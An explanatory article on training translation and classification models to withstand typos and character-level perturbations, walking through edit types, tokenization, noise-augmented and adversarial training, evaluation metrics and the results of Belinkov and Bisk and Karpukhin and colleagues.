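# Training text models to withstand typos and character-level attacks

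## Character errors, text models and training on noise

A character perturbation is a small change to the letters of a text that a reader can still understand, such as swapping two letters, dropping one or adding one. People make such errors whenever they type. Some also make them deliberately, to get a word past a spam filter or a content moderator, as Sperduti and Moreo (2025) note in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*. Programs that translate, classify or answer questions about text often handle these errors much worse than readers do. One remedy is to train the program on text that contains them. The errors can come from a random rule, from lists of real misspellings, or from a search for the ones that degrade the model's performance most. Two recurring research questions are whether a model trained on one kind of error also withstands other kinds, a property known as transfer,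 and how much the training reduces accuracy on text without errors.

### The edits, and where the errors come from

Most experiments build their errors from a few edits, shown here on one word.

| Edit | What changes | "doctor" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | two adjacent letters trade places | docotr |
| Deletion | one letter drops out | docor |
| Insertion | an extra letter appears | docltor |
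| Substitution | another letter replaces one letter | dobtor |
| Keyboard slip | a neighbouring key replaces one letter | doctir |
| Middle scrambling | all letters except the first and last change order | dtocor |
| Full scrambling | all letters change order | otrcdo |

Papers define and count character errors differently, which matters when comparing their results. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, swapped letters only in words of four letters or more and never moved the first or last letter. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, also kept the first and last letters fixed, citing studies of how people read scrambled words. Neither paper's swaps would therefore produce the ordinary typo "doctro". The usual measure of errors, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions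 that turns one text into another, so a swap normally counts as two edits, but Jones and colleagues count it as one.

Synthetic noise consists of errors produced by a rule. A natural misspelling is an error that a person made while writing, left in its original sentence. An injected misspelling, which falls between the two, is a real error taken from a list and inserted into an otherwise clean sentence.

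Belinkov and Bisk, whose translation experiments are among the best known in the field, injected their "natural noise" into text because they had no collection of translated sentences with genuine errors. They built look-up tables of misspellings from French Wikipedia edits, from German Wikipedia revisions and language learners' texts, and from Czech essays by non-native writers. They then replaced every word that had an entry in the table with one of its misspellings, picked at random where there were several. Sperduti and Moreo class the result as "hybrid" for this reason.

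Injection preserves the form of human errors, including many that a simple rule would miss, such as wrong Czech inflections, but loses their frequency and context. The tables covered 41 per cent of the words in the French test text, 40 per cent in the German and 51 per cent in the Czech, a far higher density of errors than in most writing. The German table had entries for only 1,344 words, with about two and a half errors each, so a model trained on text from that table can memorise many of the misspellings. Success on injected misspellings is therefore weaker evidence about real writing than the word "natural" suggests. The distinction between natural and rule-generated errors is also not sharp because, as Sperduti and Moreo point out, a person could happen to make the same error that a rule produced.

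### How a model reads a misspelled word

A neural network first turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that training has adjusted to be useful for the task. How the network handles the typo "doctro" depends on what unit of text each vector represents.

A word-level model has one vector for each word in a fixed vocabulary. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) reports that translation models typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. "Doctro", a misspelling of "doctor", has no vector, so the model usually replaces it with a general symbol for unknown words, the same one it would use for a rare surname. This discards the letters, leaving only the neighbouring words as clues to what was meant.

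A character convolutional network (character CNN) builds the vector for a word from its letters. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015) describe the procedure in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*. Each letter has a short vector of its own. A filter, which is a small grid of learned numbers, slides along the word and scores every window of, say, three letters. The network keeps only the filter's highest score:

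$$y = \max_i \tanh\big(\langle C_{i:i+w-1}, H\rangle + b\big)$$

where $C$ holds the letter vectors, $H$ is the filter, $w$ its width and $b$ a constant. Hundreds of filters give hundreds of such scores, and these together represent the word. In effect each filter looks for one letter sequence. With markers for the start and end of the word, "doctor" has six three-letter windows, and "doctro" shares the first three of them. Much of the representation can survive. Kim and colleagues found that their character model placed "loooook" next to "look", while the word-level model had no vector for it at all.

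This tolerance has limits. The same model put "hhs" among the nearest neighbours of "his", which it resembles in spelling but not in meaning. Typos are also more likely to affect wide filters than narrow ones. Belinkov and Bisk used filters six characters wide, and every six-character window of "doctor" contains at least one of the letters that "doctro" moves, so a filter can score only a partial match.

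Subword models, the third type, include most current language models. They split text into tokens, which are whole words if they are common and pieces of words if they are not. The usual way of choosing the pieces is byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich and colleagues adapted from a compression algorithm to eliminate unknown words. It starts with single characters, counts which adjacent pair occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats this thousands of times. To read a new word, the tokenizer (the program that does the splitting) applies the same merges in the same order. In Sennrich and colleagues' toy example, merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

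A misspelling also changes how a word is tokenized. When two letters of "doctor" are swapped, the tokenizer's merges can no longer join the letters into one token. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) show in *TokSuite* that GPT-4o's tokenizer has "doctor" as a single token but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". Llama-3.2's tokenizer splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro", and that of the older model mBERT splits it into "doc" and "tro". None of these splits uses the well-trained vector for "doctor". The pieces may also have meanings of their own. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", which is one token, while the misspelling "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg". *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) contrasts typos with fillers such as "um", which lengthen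 a prompt but don't change the tokens of its other words.

These examples may overstate how much of the harm comes from the splitting itself. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that language models were robust to correctly spelled text split into unusual pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers. One used the tokenizer of ByT5, which treats every byte (for English, every letter) as a unit, so it reads "doctro" as the letters of "doctor" with the last two swapped. This model lost 4 per cent of its accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors, against 11 per cent for the average model. But on English noise, a category that includes typos, scanning errors and lost spaces, it lost 14 per cent, against an average of 15. Reading letters helps with some errors but barely with others, and it makes the input several times longer.

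No way of splitting text into tokens helps when an error forms another word. Changing "week" to "weak" in a sentence about the number of days in a week made six of the fourteen models choose a wrong answer, although both words were tokens in their vocabularies.

### Two training objectives

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written $\theta$, to lower its loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model's output $f_\theta(x)$ for a text $x$ departs from the right answer $y$. Ordinary training averages the loss over clean texts. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write out two alternatives for images, and both carry over to text if edits take the place of changes to pixels. Noise-augmented training minimises the expected loss over randomly damaged text:

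$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim q(\cdot \mid x)} \big[\, \ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y) \,\big]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a damaged copy of $x$, and $q$ specifies which edits are made, in how many words, and how often. In practice, the experimenter draws one or a few damaged copies of each training text and trains on them as usual.

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss over a set $B(x)$ of permitted texts, for instance all texts within two edits of $x$:

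$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y) \Big]$$

Suppose a sentence has a thousand permitted versions, all equally likely under $q$, and the model has a loss of 10 on one of them and 0 on the rest. The average loss is only 0.01, so noise-augmented training has almost nothing left to correct. The worst-case loss is 10, and adversarial training works on that one version alone. Noise-augmented training is meant to produce a model that typical errors rarely fool, while adversarial training is meant to produce one that no permitted error fools. Adversarial training also has to search for the most harmful version again as the model changes, because that version depends on the current parameters, whereas $q$ can stay the same throughout training.

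Robey and colleagues summarise two known drawbacks: models trained on random perturbations remain vulnerable to ones an attacker chooses, and training on worst-case perturbations lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Their own experiments used images, so both points need separate evidence for text.

With text, experimenters usually can't compute the maximum loss because there are too many permitted versions to check, so they search for damaging edits instead. Jones and colleagues calculate that, if each word may have one edit, the four words "the movie was miserable" have 431,842,320 permitted versions, and film reviews in a standard test set have about $10^{97}$ on average. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) make the single edit that raises the loss most among the positions they try, then look for the next. A black-box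 search uses only the model's outputs, while a white-box search uses its parameters and gradients. HotFlip, a white-box method, chooses which character to replace by using gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes. Adversarial training on text therefore uses the worst errors that a search found, which may not be the worst possible.

The literature does not consistently distinguish adversarial training from noise-augmented training. Belinkov and Bisk describe their training on noisy text as a form of adversarial training, but it is noise-augmented training because the errors came from rules and lists and did not target the model's weaknesses. Either method can also include a consistency loss, a term that penalises different outputs for the clean and damaged versions of a text.

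### Measuring damage and robustness

Translation experiments mostly report BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one. *TensorBLEU* (2025) gives the standard formula, here with equal weights and on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big)$$

The precision $p_n$ is the share of the machine's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the human translation. Each sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the human translation, so repeating "the" does not inflate the score. The factor BP lowers the score of translations that are too short. One wrong word in the middle of a long sentence prevents matches for one single word, two pairs, three triples and four four-word sequences, which is partly why BLEU falls steeply when misspelled words are left untranslated.

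Clean BLEU is the score on undamaged input. BLEU scores are safest to compare within a single paper. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found that switching between common BLEU settings alone changed the score by up to 1.8 points, as much as some of the improvements that papers report.

For classification there are three accuracies, which Jones and colleagues define precisely. Clean accuracy is the share of undamaged texts that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of texts that it gets right under every permitted perturbation:

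$$\text{acc}_{\text{rob}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x}) = y]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a text scores 0 if the model fails on any version in $B(x)$. Attack accuracy is the share of texts the model gets right when it is tested only on the one version of each that a particular search returned.

Attack accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a model that is right on every permitted version of a text is also right on the one the search picked. The search may miss a version that the model would get wrong, so a weak search makes the bound loose. Jones and colleagues could measure both accuracies for one of their own systems because it reduced the many versions of a text to a few distinct inputs. Averaged over six tasks, the system's attack accuracy was 73.4 per cent and its robust accuracy was 71.3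 per cent. The gap is small partly because there were so few inputs left to search.

Different attacks can give very different estimates of an ordinary model's robustness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that an older attack, DeepWordBug, succeeded 60.51 per cent of the time against a BERT classifier of news articles. Their own attack succeeded 98.51 per cent of the time against the same model, with about four edits per text instead of twelve. Someone who had tried only DeepWordBug would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. The two attacks do not choose from exactly the same edits, so the comparison does not isolate how well each one searches. A robustness figure therefore means little without a list of the edits the attack was allowed to make.

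Some evaluations do not search for errors that fool a particular model. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) corrupts a body of text once, with random swaps, deletions, insertions and keyboard slips, and tests every model on the same copy. This compares models fairly and gives a reasonable estimate of how they handle typical typos of those four kinds. A model that does well on this test can still fail on a misspelling chosen to target it.

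## Translators trained on scrambled and mistyped words, 2017 to 2018

Two studies from 2017 trained models on text with damaged words and tested them on kinds of damage left out of the training. Sperduti and Moreo count both among the works that revived research on misspellings. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) used only synthetic noise in the earlier study, *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*. They swapped neighbouring letters, scrambled the middle letters of every word, or replaced characters with random ones ("flipping").

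Their first task was morphological tagging, in which a model labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical features such as number or tense. A tagger trained on clean English labelled about 95 per cent of words correctly in clean text and about 80 per cent in noisy text. Training on the same kind of noise as in the test raised accuracy on noisy text to above 90 per cent. Training on swaps raised accuracy on scrambled words by about ten points but slightly lowered it on flipped characters. Training on flips improved accuracy on both swaps and scrambled words.

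Heigold and colleagues took German-to-English translation models already trained on clean text and trained them further on a mix of sentences, half of them clean and half containing swaps, flips or scrambled words. A model that read its input letter by letter improved from 5.4 to 20.0 BLEU on scrambled text, and its score on clean text barely changed, from 30.7 to 30.6. A subword model improved less, from 3.6 to 9.4, and lost 1.2 points on clean text. None of these tests included errors that people had made, which Heigold and colleagues left to future work.

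### Three translators and their test texts

Belinkov and Bisk added such errors to TED talks in French, German and Czech, and translated the talks into English with three systems. Char2char reads and writes single characters. Nematus uses subword tokens from byte-pair encoding. The third system, a character CNN with 1,000 filters, writes whole English words. Belinkov and Bisk used existing German and Czech versions of char2char and Nematus, and trained the CNN on 235,000 French, 210,000 German and 122,000 Czech sentences with their translations. They did not retrain char2char or Nematus on noise, so their results for training on noisy text come from the CNN and a simpler model with the same general design.

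Belinkov and Bisk made four noisy versions of each text, each with one type of error: swapped letters, scrambled letters in the middle of words, fully scrambled words, or keyboard slips. Full scrambling and keyboard slips affected every word, and the other two affected all but the shortest. Hardly anyone makes that many errors, so the scores reflect an extreme case. However, they also varied the share of damaged words in German and found that scores dropped substantially even when the share was low.

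The misspellings for a fifth version came from different kinds of writers in each language. The French ones come from Max and Wisniewski (2010), *Mining Naturally-occurring Corrections and Paraphrases from Wikipedia's Revision History*. They compared successive versions of Wikipedia articles and kept edits that replaced up to seven words. To find spelling errors, they took the single-word changes, looked up both words in a spell-checker's dictionary and discarded pairs that differed by too many letters. This left 72,493 errors that are not French words and 74,100 that are valid words in the wrong place, such as "ses" (his or her) for "ces" (these). Almost a third of the corrections to non-words changed only an accent.

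The German list combines two sources. Zesch (2012), in *Measuring Contextual Fitness Using Error Contexts Extracted from the Wikipedia Revision History*, collected 200 German errors in which one valid word had replaced another, such as "honey" for "money" in English. Boyd, Hana and colleagues describe the other source, a collection of texts from language examinations, in *The MERLIN corpus*. Belinkov and Bisk's German table holds roughly 3,400 errors, so most presumably come from language learners. The Czech errors come from essays by non-native learners and by Czech pupils with a Romani background, according to Šebesta, Bedřichová and colleagues (2017), *CzeSL Grammatical Error Correction Dataset (CzeSL-GEC)*.

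Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word that had an entry in these tables. The German and Czech tables covered short words better than long ones. Of the words with more than four letters, the German table covered only 25 per cent and the Czech table 32 per cent.

### Damage to models trained on clean text

The French CNN scored 42.54 BLEU on clean text, 17.42 on misspellings, 8.26 on keyboard slips and 1.71 on fully scrambled words. The misspellings left 59 per cent of the French words intact, while the keyboard noise changed all of them, so the higher score on misspellings does not necessarily mean that a misspelled word is easier to translate than one with a keyboard slip.

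Reading letters instead of subword tokens gave little protection. On German text, keyboard typos cut the CNN's score from 34.79 to 6.40, char2char's from 29.97 to 2.96 and Nematus's from 34.22 to 0.61. On German misspellings, the three systems scored between 10.68 and 14.02.

The systems failed in different ways. Belinkov and Bisk tested them on a German version of a popular internet text, written in scrambled words, about people's ability to read scrambled words. Nematus copied most of the scrambled German into its output. Char2char produced a repetitive sentence about Cambridge that was unrelated to the original, and the CNN's output included the phrase "a little bit of crude oil". A German speaker who had never seen the text translated it easily.

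Newer systems lose much less quality. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, estimated how much French-to-English translation would worsen if every word contained a swap. A conventional model trained only on that language pair would lose 66 points on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, while GPT-3.5 would lose about 6.

An alternative to retraining is to correct the spelling first. Belinkov and Bisk tested this with Google's spell-checkers, accepting the first suggestion for every flagged error, and then ran the result through Google Translate.

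| BLEU of Google Translate | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 43.3 | 38.7 | 26.5 |
| Misspelled text | 16.7 | 18.6 | 12.3 |
| Misspelled text after spell-checking | 21.4 | 25.0 | 11.2 |

Spell-checking recovered about a third of the loss in German and less than a fifth in French, and it made the Czech translations worse. For Czech, the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, and choosing among them would have required a good model of the grammar.

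Errors that form valid words may be another reason for the poor results, since a dictionary lookup cannot detect them. When Max and Wisniewski evaluated the open-source checker hunspell, its suggestions included the right word for 95 per cent of the non-words but only 65 per cent of the valid words. It also offered between four and nine suggestions on average, so the first could be wrong even when the right word was on the list. The test is therefore better evidence about automatically accepting a checker's first suggestion than about spelling correction in general.

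### Averaging the letters of a word

Belinkov and Bisk tried two remedies. The first was a representation that ignores the order of letters. Their meanChar model represents a word of $n$ letters by the average of its letter vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

Reordering the letters doesn't change this sum, so "noise", "nosie" and "iones" all have the same vector, and no training on scrambled words is necessary. The French meanChar model, trained on clean text, scored 34.26 on both clean and scrambled text. The CNN, also trained on clean text, scored 42.54 on clean text and 1.71 on scrambled text.

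The model loses about eight points on clean text because it discards letter order. It represents "from" and "form" identically, so it can distinguish them only by the neighbouring words. Averaging also doesn't help with errors that change which letters a word contains. A keyboard slip in a five-letter word changes one of the five letters being averaged, and the French model's score fell to 4.27 on keyboard slips and 12.58 on misspellings.

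In Czech, meanChar scored only 3.73 even on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that the language's complex word forms may be responsible, but their other results suggest that some training runs also went badly. Because scrambling does not alter the average, training this model on a mix of fully scrambled and keyboard-damaged sentences is equivalent to training it on a mix of clean and keyboard-damaged ones. The Czech model trained on that mix scored 9.97 on scrambled text, well above the model trained only on clean sentences. In French the same mix scored 13.60, against 31.88 for training on keyboard noise alone, while in German it scored 26.59 against 10.04. These erratic differences make the meanChar results weak evidence about how well averaging combines with noisy training.

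### Training on one kind of error and testing on another

The second remedy, training on noisy text, worked much more consistently with the CNN. For each kind of noise, Belinkov and Bisk made a damaged copy of the training text and trained a new model on it. For mixtures, they picked one kind of noise at random for each sentence. The table gives the BLEU scores for French. The last column is the mean of the other six.

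| Trained on | Clean | Misspellings | Keyboard | Swap | Middle scrambling | Full scrambling | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 17.42 | 8.26 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 15.03 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 16.43 | 4.85 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 23.20 |
| Middle scrambling | 42.46 | 18.22 | 6.20 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 25.77 |
| Full scrambling | 39.53 | 16.63 | 3.11 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 29.60 |
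| Keyboard | 38.49 | 16.86 | 38.88 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 19.10 |
| Misspellings | 28.77 | 36.00 | 6.61 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 15.54 |
| Full scrambling + keyboard | 39.23 | 18.71 | 38.22 | 38.85 | 38.89 | 39.13 | 35.51 |
| Full scrambling + misspellings | 36.86 | 33.89 | 6.67 | 38.95 | 38.44 | 38.63 | 32.24 |
| Keyboard + misspellings | 38.47 | 34.66 | 38.62 | 17.33 | 10.54 | 1.52 | 23.52 |
| All three | 36.97 | 31.77 | 35.25 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.70 |

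Every model did well on the kind of noise it was trained on. Among the three scrambling noises, robustness carried over from more severe noise to milder noise but not the reverse. The model trained on full scrambling scored about 39 on swaps and on middle scrambling, while the model trained on swaps scored 2.72 on full scrambling. In fully scrambled text, the only reliable information about a word is which letters it contains, and both milder noises preserve that. A model trained on swaps can still rely on the first and last letters and most of the letter order, all of which full scrambling destroys.

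Training on scrambling, keyboard slips or misspellings did not help a model handle the other two. Training on any one of the four synthetic noises moved the French score on misspellings by at most one point from the 17.42 of the model trained on clean text. The changes were smaller in German, and in Czech all four were losses. The French model trained on misspellings scored 6.61 on keyboard slips, below the 8.26 of the model trained on clean text.

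Training on a mixture of noises made models robust to each kind in it. Models trained on the mix of three noises had the best mean score in every language: 35.70 in French, 30.70 in German and 20.10 in Czech. On each of those three noises, the French mixed model scored three to four points below the model trained on that noise alone. Part of that gap may be because the training text was no larger, so each noise appeared in only a third of the sentences.

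The French mean also understates how much the choice of mixture matters for human errors, because three of the six test conditions are scrambling, which favours any model trained on it. The mix of full scrambling and keyboard slips has a mean of 35.51, nearly the same as the three-way mix, but it scored only 18.71 on misspellings, while the three-way mix scored 31.77.

### How far the training results reach

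Memorised table entries may account for much of the success on misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk measured the share of words in the test text that never occurred in the training text. For synthetic noise this share was higher than for clean text, so the models had to cope with many new letter strings. For misspellings it was about the same as for clean text, so a model trained on misspellings had already seen most of the misspelled forms in its test. That may be why the German model scored 34.59 on misspellings, almost equal to the 34.79 that the model trained on clean text scored on clean text. The experiment did not test misspellings of words outside the tables.

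A second limitation is that the noisy copy replaced the clean training text instead of being added to it. In the copy with misspellings, every word with an entry in the table appears misspelled, so its correct spelling is missing from training unless it is also listed as an error for another word. If two valid words are listed as errors for each other, as "ses" and "ces" could be, the model may even learn the wrong meaning for a correctly spelled word. About 41 per cent of the words in the clean French test text had entries in the table, which probably helps explain why the model trained on misspellings scored 28.77 on that text, nearly 14 points below the model trained on clean text.

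The large loss is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy on clean text a translator must lose to become robust to misspellings. Heigold and colleagues kept half of their sentences clean, and their letter-based translator lost only a tenth of a point. But their data, noise and starting model also differed from Belinkov and Bisk's, so the effect of the clean sentences can't be isolated. Belinkov and Bisk's results also vary widely. Their French model trained on middle scrambling lost less than a tenth of a point on clean text. Middle scrambling leaves words of up to three letters unchanged, and the shuffle sometimes returns a short word to its correct spelling, so some clean words remained in training.

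The model also trained on the same damaged version of each sentence every time, although a program could have generated new errors on each pass through the data. New errors would have exposed the model to many more variants of each word and made it harder to fit particular misspellings. The table therefore shows a lack of transfer for this training method with these four synthetic noises, but does not rule out transfer with a different method.

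### What the filters learned

The CNN succeeded with the three-way mix even though its filters match letters in order and full scrambling destroys that order. Belinkov and Bisk suggested that different filters specialise in different kinds of noise. A filter can also ignore order by giving every position equal weight, which makes it compute something close to the average in meanChar.

To look for this, they measured how much each filter's weights vary across its six positions. Each letter vector has 25 components. If $H^{(k)}_{j,d}$ is the weight that filter $k$ gives to component $d$ of the letter in position $j$, the measure for that component is

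$$s_d = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000} \operatorname{Var}_{j=1,\dots,6}\big(H^{(k)}_{j,d}\big)$$

A value near zero means the filters treat all six positions alike. The model trained on full scrambling had by far the lowest values, so it came close to averaging letters without being built to do so. Models trained on keyboard slips or misspellings had high values, which fits filters that detect particular letter sequences. The model trained on all three kinds of noise fell in between.

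This supports the account of how a CNN copes with scrambling but does not establish that filters specialise, because the measure averages over all 1,000 filters. An intermediate value could mean that some filters ignore order while others depend on it, or that every filter depends on it a little. Telling these cases apart would require the variances of individual filters.

### The errors missing from the synthetic noise

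Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of the German errors by hand to understand why synthetic noise had not prepared the models for misspellings. They classed 34 per cent as phonetic, where the writer spelled a word roughly as it sounds ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem"), and 32 per cent as omissions ("erfaren" for "erfahren"). The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters ("Eltren" for "Eltern") and inserted letters. With so few examples, either percentage could easily be off by fifteen points. Phonetic errors may also make up a larger share of errors among language learners than among native speakers typing quickly.

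The count nevertheless shows a gap in the training noise, which cannot produce omissions because swaps, both kinds of scrambling and keyboard slips all leave a word with the same number of letters. Apart from accents, most of the frequent corrections that Max and Wisniewski found in French non-words also add or remove a letter, often one of a double consonant. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that realistic synthetic errors would probably need explicit knowledge of sounds and grammar, but Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, made translators more robust to injected misspellings by training them on random edits that included deletions and insertions.

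## Random edits that carried over to real misspellings, 2019

Karpukhin and colleagues trained models to translate German, French and Czech into English on the TED talks that Belinkov and Bisk had used. Their models also build each word's vector with a character CNN, but pass the vectors to a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. During training, a program edited each word with a probability of 40 per cent. It was equally likely to delete a letter, insert one, substitute one or swap two neighbours, and it picked the position at random.

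Each word had a 60 per cent chance of being left unedited, so a twenty-word sentence had only about one chance in 27,000 of escaping all edits, and the model saw hardly any long sentences without errors. It still saw the correct spelling of every common word many times, which Belinkov and Bisk's training on misspellings had largely prevented. The program also drew new errors on every pass through the data, so the model saw a changing sample of the nearly 300 misspellings that these rules allow for a five-letter word.

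Karpukhin and colleagues injected misspellings from the French, German and Czech lists into the test data and kept them out of training. The table's second column gives the share of words that the injection changed. The rows with the fewest misspellings come from the preprint, which includes one more noise level than the published paper.

| Language | Words misspelled | BLEU, trained on clean text | BLEU, trained with random edits | Share of lost BLEU recovered |
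|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | none | 34.20 | 33.53 | |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | 15% |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | 54% |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50% |
| French | none | 39.61 | 39.94 | |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | 51% |
| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | 39% |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28% |
| Czech | none | 27.48 | 27.09 | |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −14% |
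| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | 19% |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | 21% |

The last column divides the gain from noisy training by the loss that the misspellings caused in the model trained on clean text. For German at the highest level of noise, this gives

$$\frac{23.34 - 12.49}{34.20 - 12.49} = \frac{10.85}{21.71} \approx 50\%$$

The shares in the rows with the fewest errors are unreliable because the misspellings lower the model's BLEU score by only one or two points there, so a small fluctuation in the score changes the share a lot.

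Random edits therefore prepared the model for human misspellings it had never seen. Its scores on clean text fell by less than one point in German and Czech and did not fall in French. But at the highest noise level, the German model still scored ten points below its result on clean text, and the French model scored twenty points below.

### Deletions helped most

To find out which of the four edits mattered, Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models on each edit alone and on each combination of three. On text with the maximum number of misspellings, the model trained without noise scored 12.49 and the model trained on all four scored 23.34.

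| Edit | BLEU, only this edit in training | BLEU, all edits except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion was the most useful edit on both measures, followed by insertion. The training text had errors in 10 per cent of words for the single-edit models and 40 per cent for the full mix, so the amount of noise may explain part of the gap between deletion alone (17.39) and the full mix (23.34). But it can't explain the effect of deletion, because the other three edits together gave 14.96, less than deletion alone, although they presumably damaged three times as many words.

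Substitution did not help on its own, but leaving it out of the mix lowered the score by three points, so both columns are necessary. Karpukhin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences of half a point or less, such as the drop from leaving out swaps, may be due to chance.

In German, training on deletions helped more than training on insertions. Karpukhin and colleagues counted how many of the injected errors a single edit could have produced, and found that one inserted letter accounts for 26.5 per cent and one deleted letter for only 16.6 per cent. These figures don't fit the explanation that deletion helps because people often drop letters.

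In the preprint, Karpukhin and colleagues conjectured that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between a word's letters, so the character CNN must learn to tolerate letters that have moved. This is plausible for wide filters. If a filter matches six particular letters in a row, a substitution leaves five of them in place, while a deletion near the start of the window shifts most of the rest. Training only on substitutions therefore does little to teach a model to match shifted letters. Karpukhin and colleagues did not examine the filters, so the conjecture remains untested.

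The same count helps explain the differences between languages. A single edit could have produced 66 per cent of the German errors, 36 per cent of the French and 55 per cent of the Czech. German has the most overlap and recovered the most, but Czech recovered less than French despite its greater overlap. Most of the Czech overlap is substitutions, which make up 42 per cent of all Czech errors. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that random substitutions imitate real ones badly. The Czech learners often confused particular pairs of consonants, such as "z" and "s", and a letter drawn from the whole alphabet rarely produces such a pair. Without substitutions, the overlap is 49 per cent for German, 26 for French and 13 for Czech, the same order as the recovery. With only three languages, this agreement could be a coincidence.

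French probably has an additional difficulty, because about half of the errors in its list are valid words used in the wrong place. A model that has learned to tolerate misspelled forms of "ces" is still likely to read "ses" as "ses" when the writer meant "ces".

### Why earlier training on random errors had failed

Belinkov and Bisk had found that training on synthetic noise gave almost no protection against the same kind of misspellings. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the difference to deletion and insertion, which the earlier experiments lacked. The two set-ups also differed in other ways. Belinkov and Bisk used a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, instead of a transformer. They damaged every eligible word and trained on one fixed noisy copy of the text.

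German allows the best comparison because the tests were nearly the same. Both changed about 40 per cent of the words, and the models trained on clean text scored 14.02 in Belinkov and Bisk's study and 12.49 in Karpukhin and colleagues' later one. In Czech, the misspellings affected 51 per cent of the words in the first study but only about 25 per cent in the second.

The results for substitutions and swaps are good evidence that deletions and insertions were necessary for most of the gain. In the new set-up, substitutions alone lowered the German score by half a point. Swaps alone raised it by a point and a half, about as much as the best synthetic mixture in the earlier study, full scrambling with keyboard slips. Both should have worked well if the transformer, the clean words or the fresh errors had produced the improvement.

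The ablation is weaker evidence that deletions would have been enough in the earlier set-up. Nobody trained Belinkov and Bisk's model on deletions, and Karpukhin and colleagues did not repeat their training with a fixed set of errors or with every word damaged. Deletions may help only when the errors keep changing or when most words are clean. The ablation also has no model trained on substitutions and swaps together, the closest match to the earlier noise.

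Karpukhin and colleagues also divided the human misspellings into two parts, trained on one and tested on the other. They report about the same results as for training on clean text, but give no figures. This strengthens the suspicion that Belinkov and Bisk's German model, which was trained and tested on misspellings from the same table, had mostly memorised that table.

Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that the human misspellings varied too little for the model to generalise. The small number of words covered may be the main problem. Random deletions affect every word of two or more letters in the training text, whereas the German table covers only a small vocabulary. The number of misspellings per word probably matters less, since a five-letter word has only five possible deletions, fewer than its possible insertions or substitutions.

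### Reddit comments

Injected misspellings can't show whether the training helps with text as people write it, so Karpukhin and colleagues also used a collection of Reddit comments with professional translations, which Michel and Neubig (2018) had assembled in *MTNT* to test translation systems on noisy text. For English and French, Michel and Neubig kept comments that had both a word absent from a large body of clean text and a line to which a language model trained on that text gave a very low probability. They discarded the most extreme cases, such as pictures made of characters. Each translation direction has about 1,000 test sentences.

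The random edits made almost no difference on these comments. The BLEU score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Karpukhin and colleagues call the finding preliminary because they did not try many kinds of noise. They give two reasons for the small effect. Misspellings are not especially common in the comments, which differ from ordinary training text mainly in new words and names, borrowings from other languages, grammar and emoticons. Many of the unusual spellings are also several edits away from the standard form. For example, French writers shorten "catholique" to "catho", and training with one random edit per word does not prepare a model for that.

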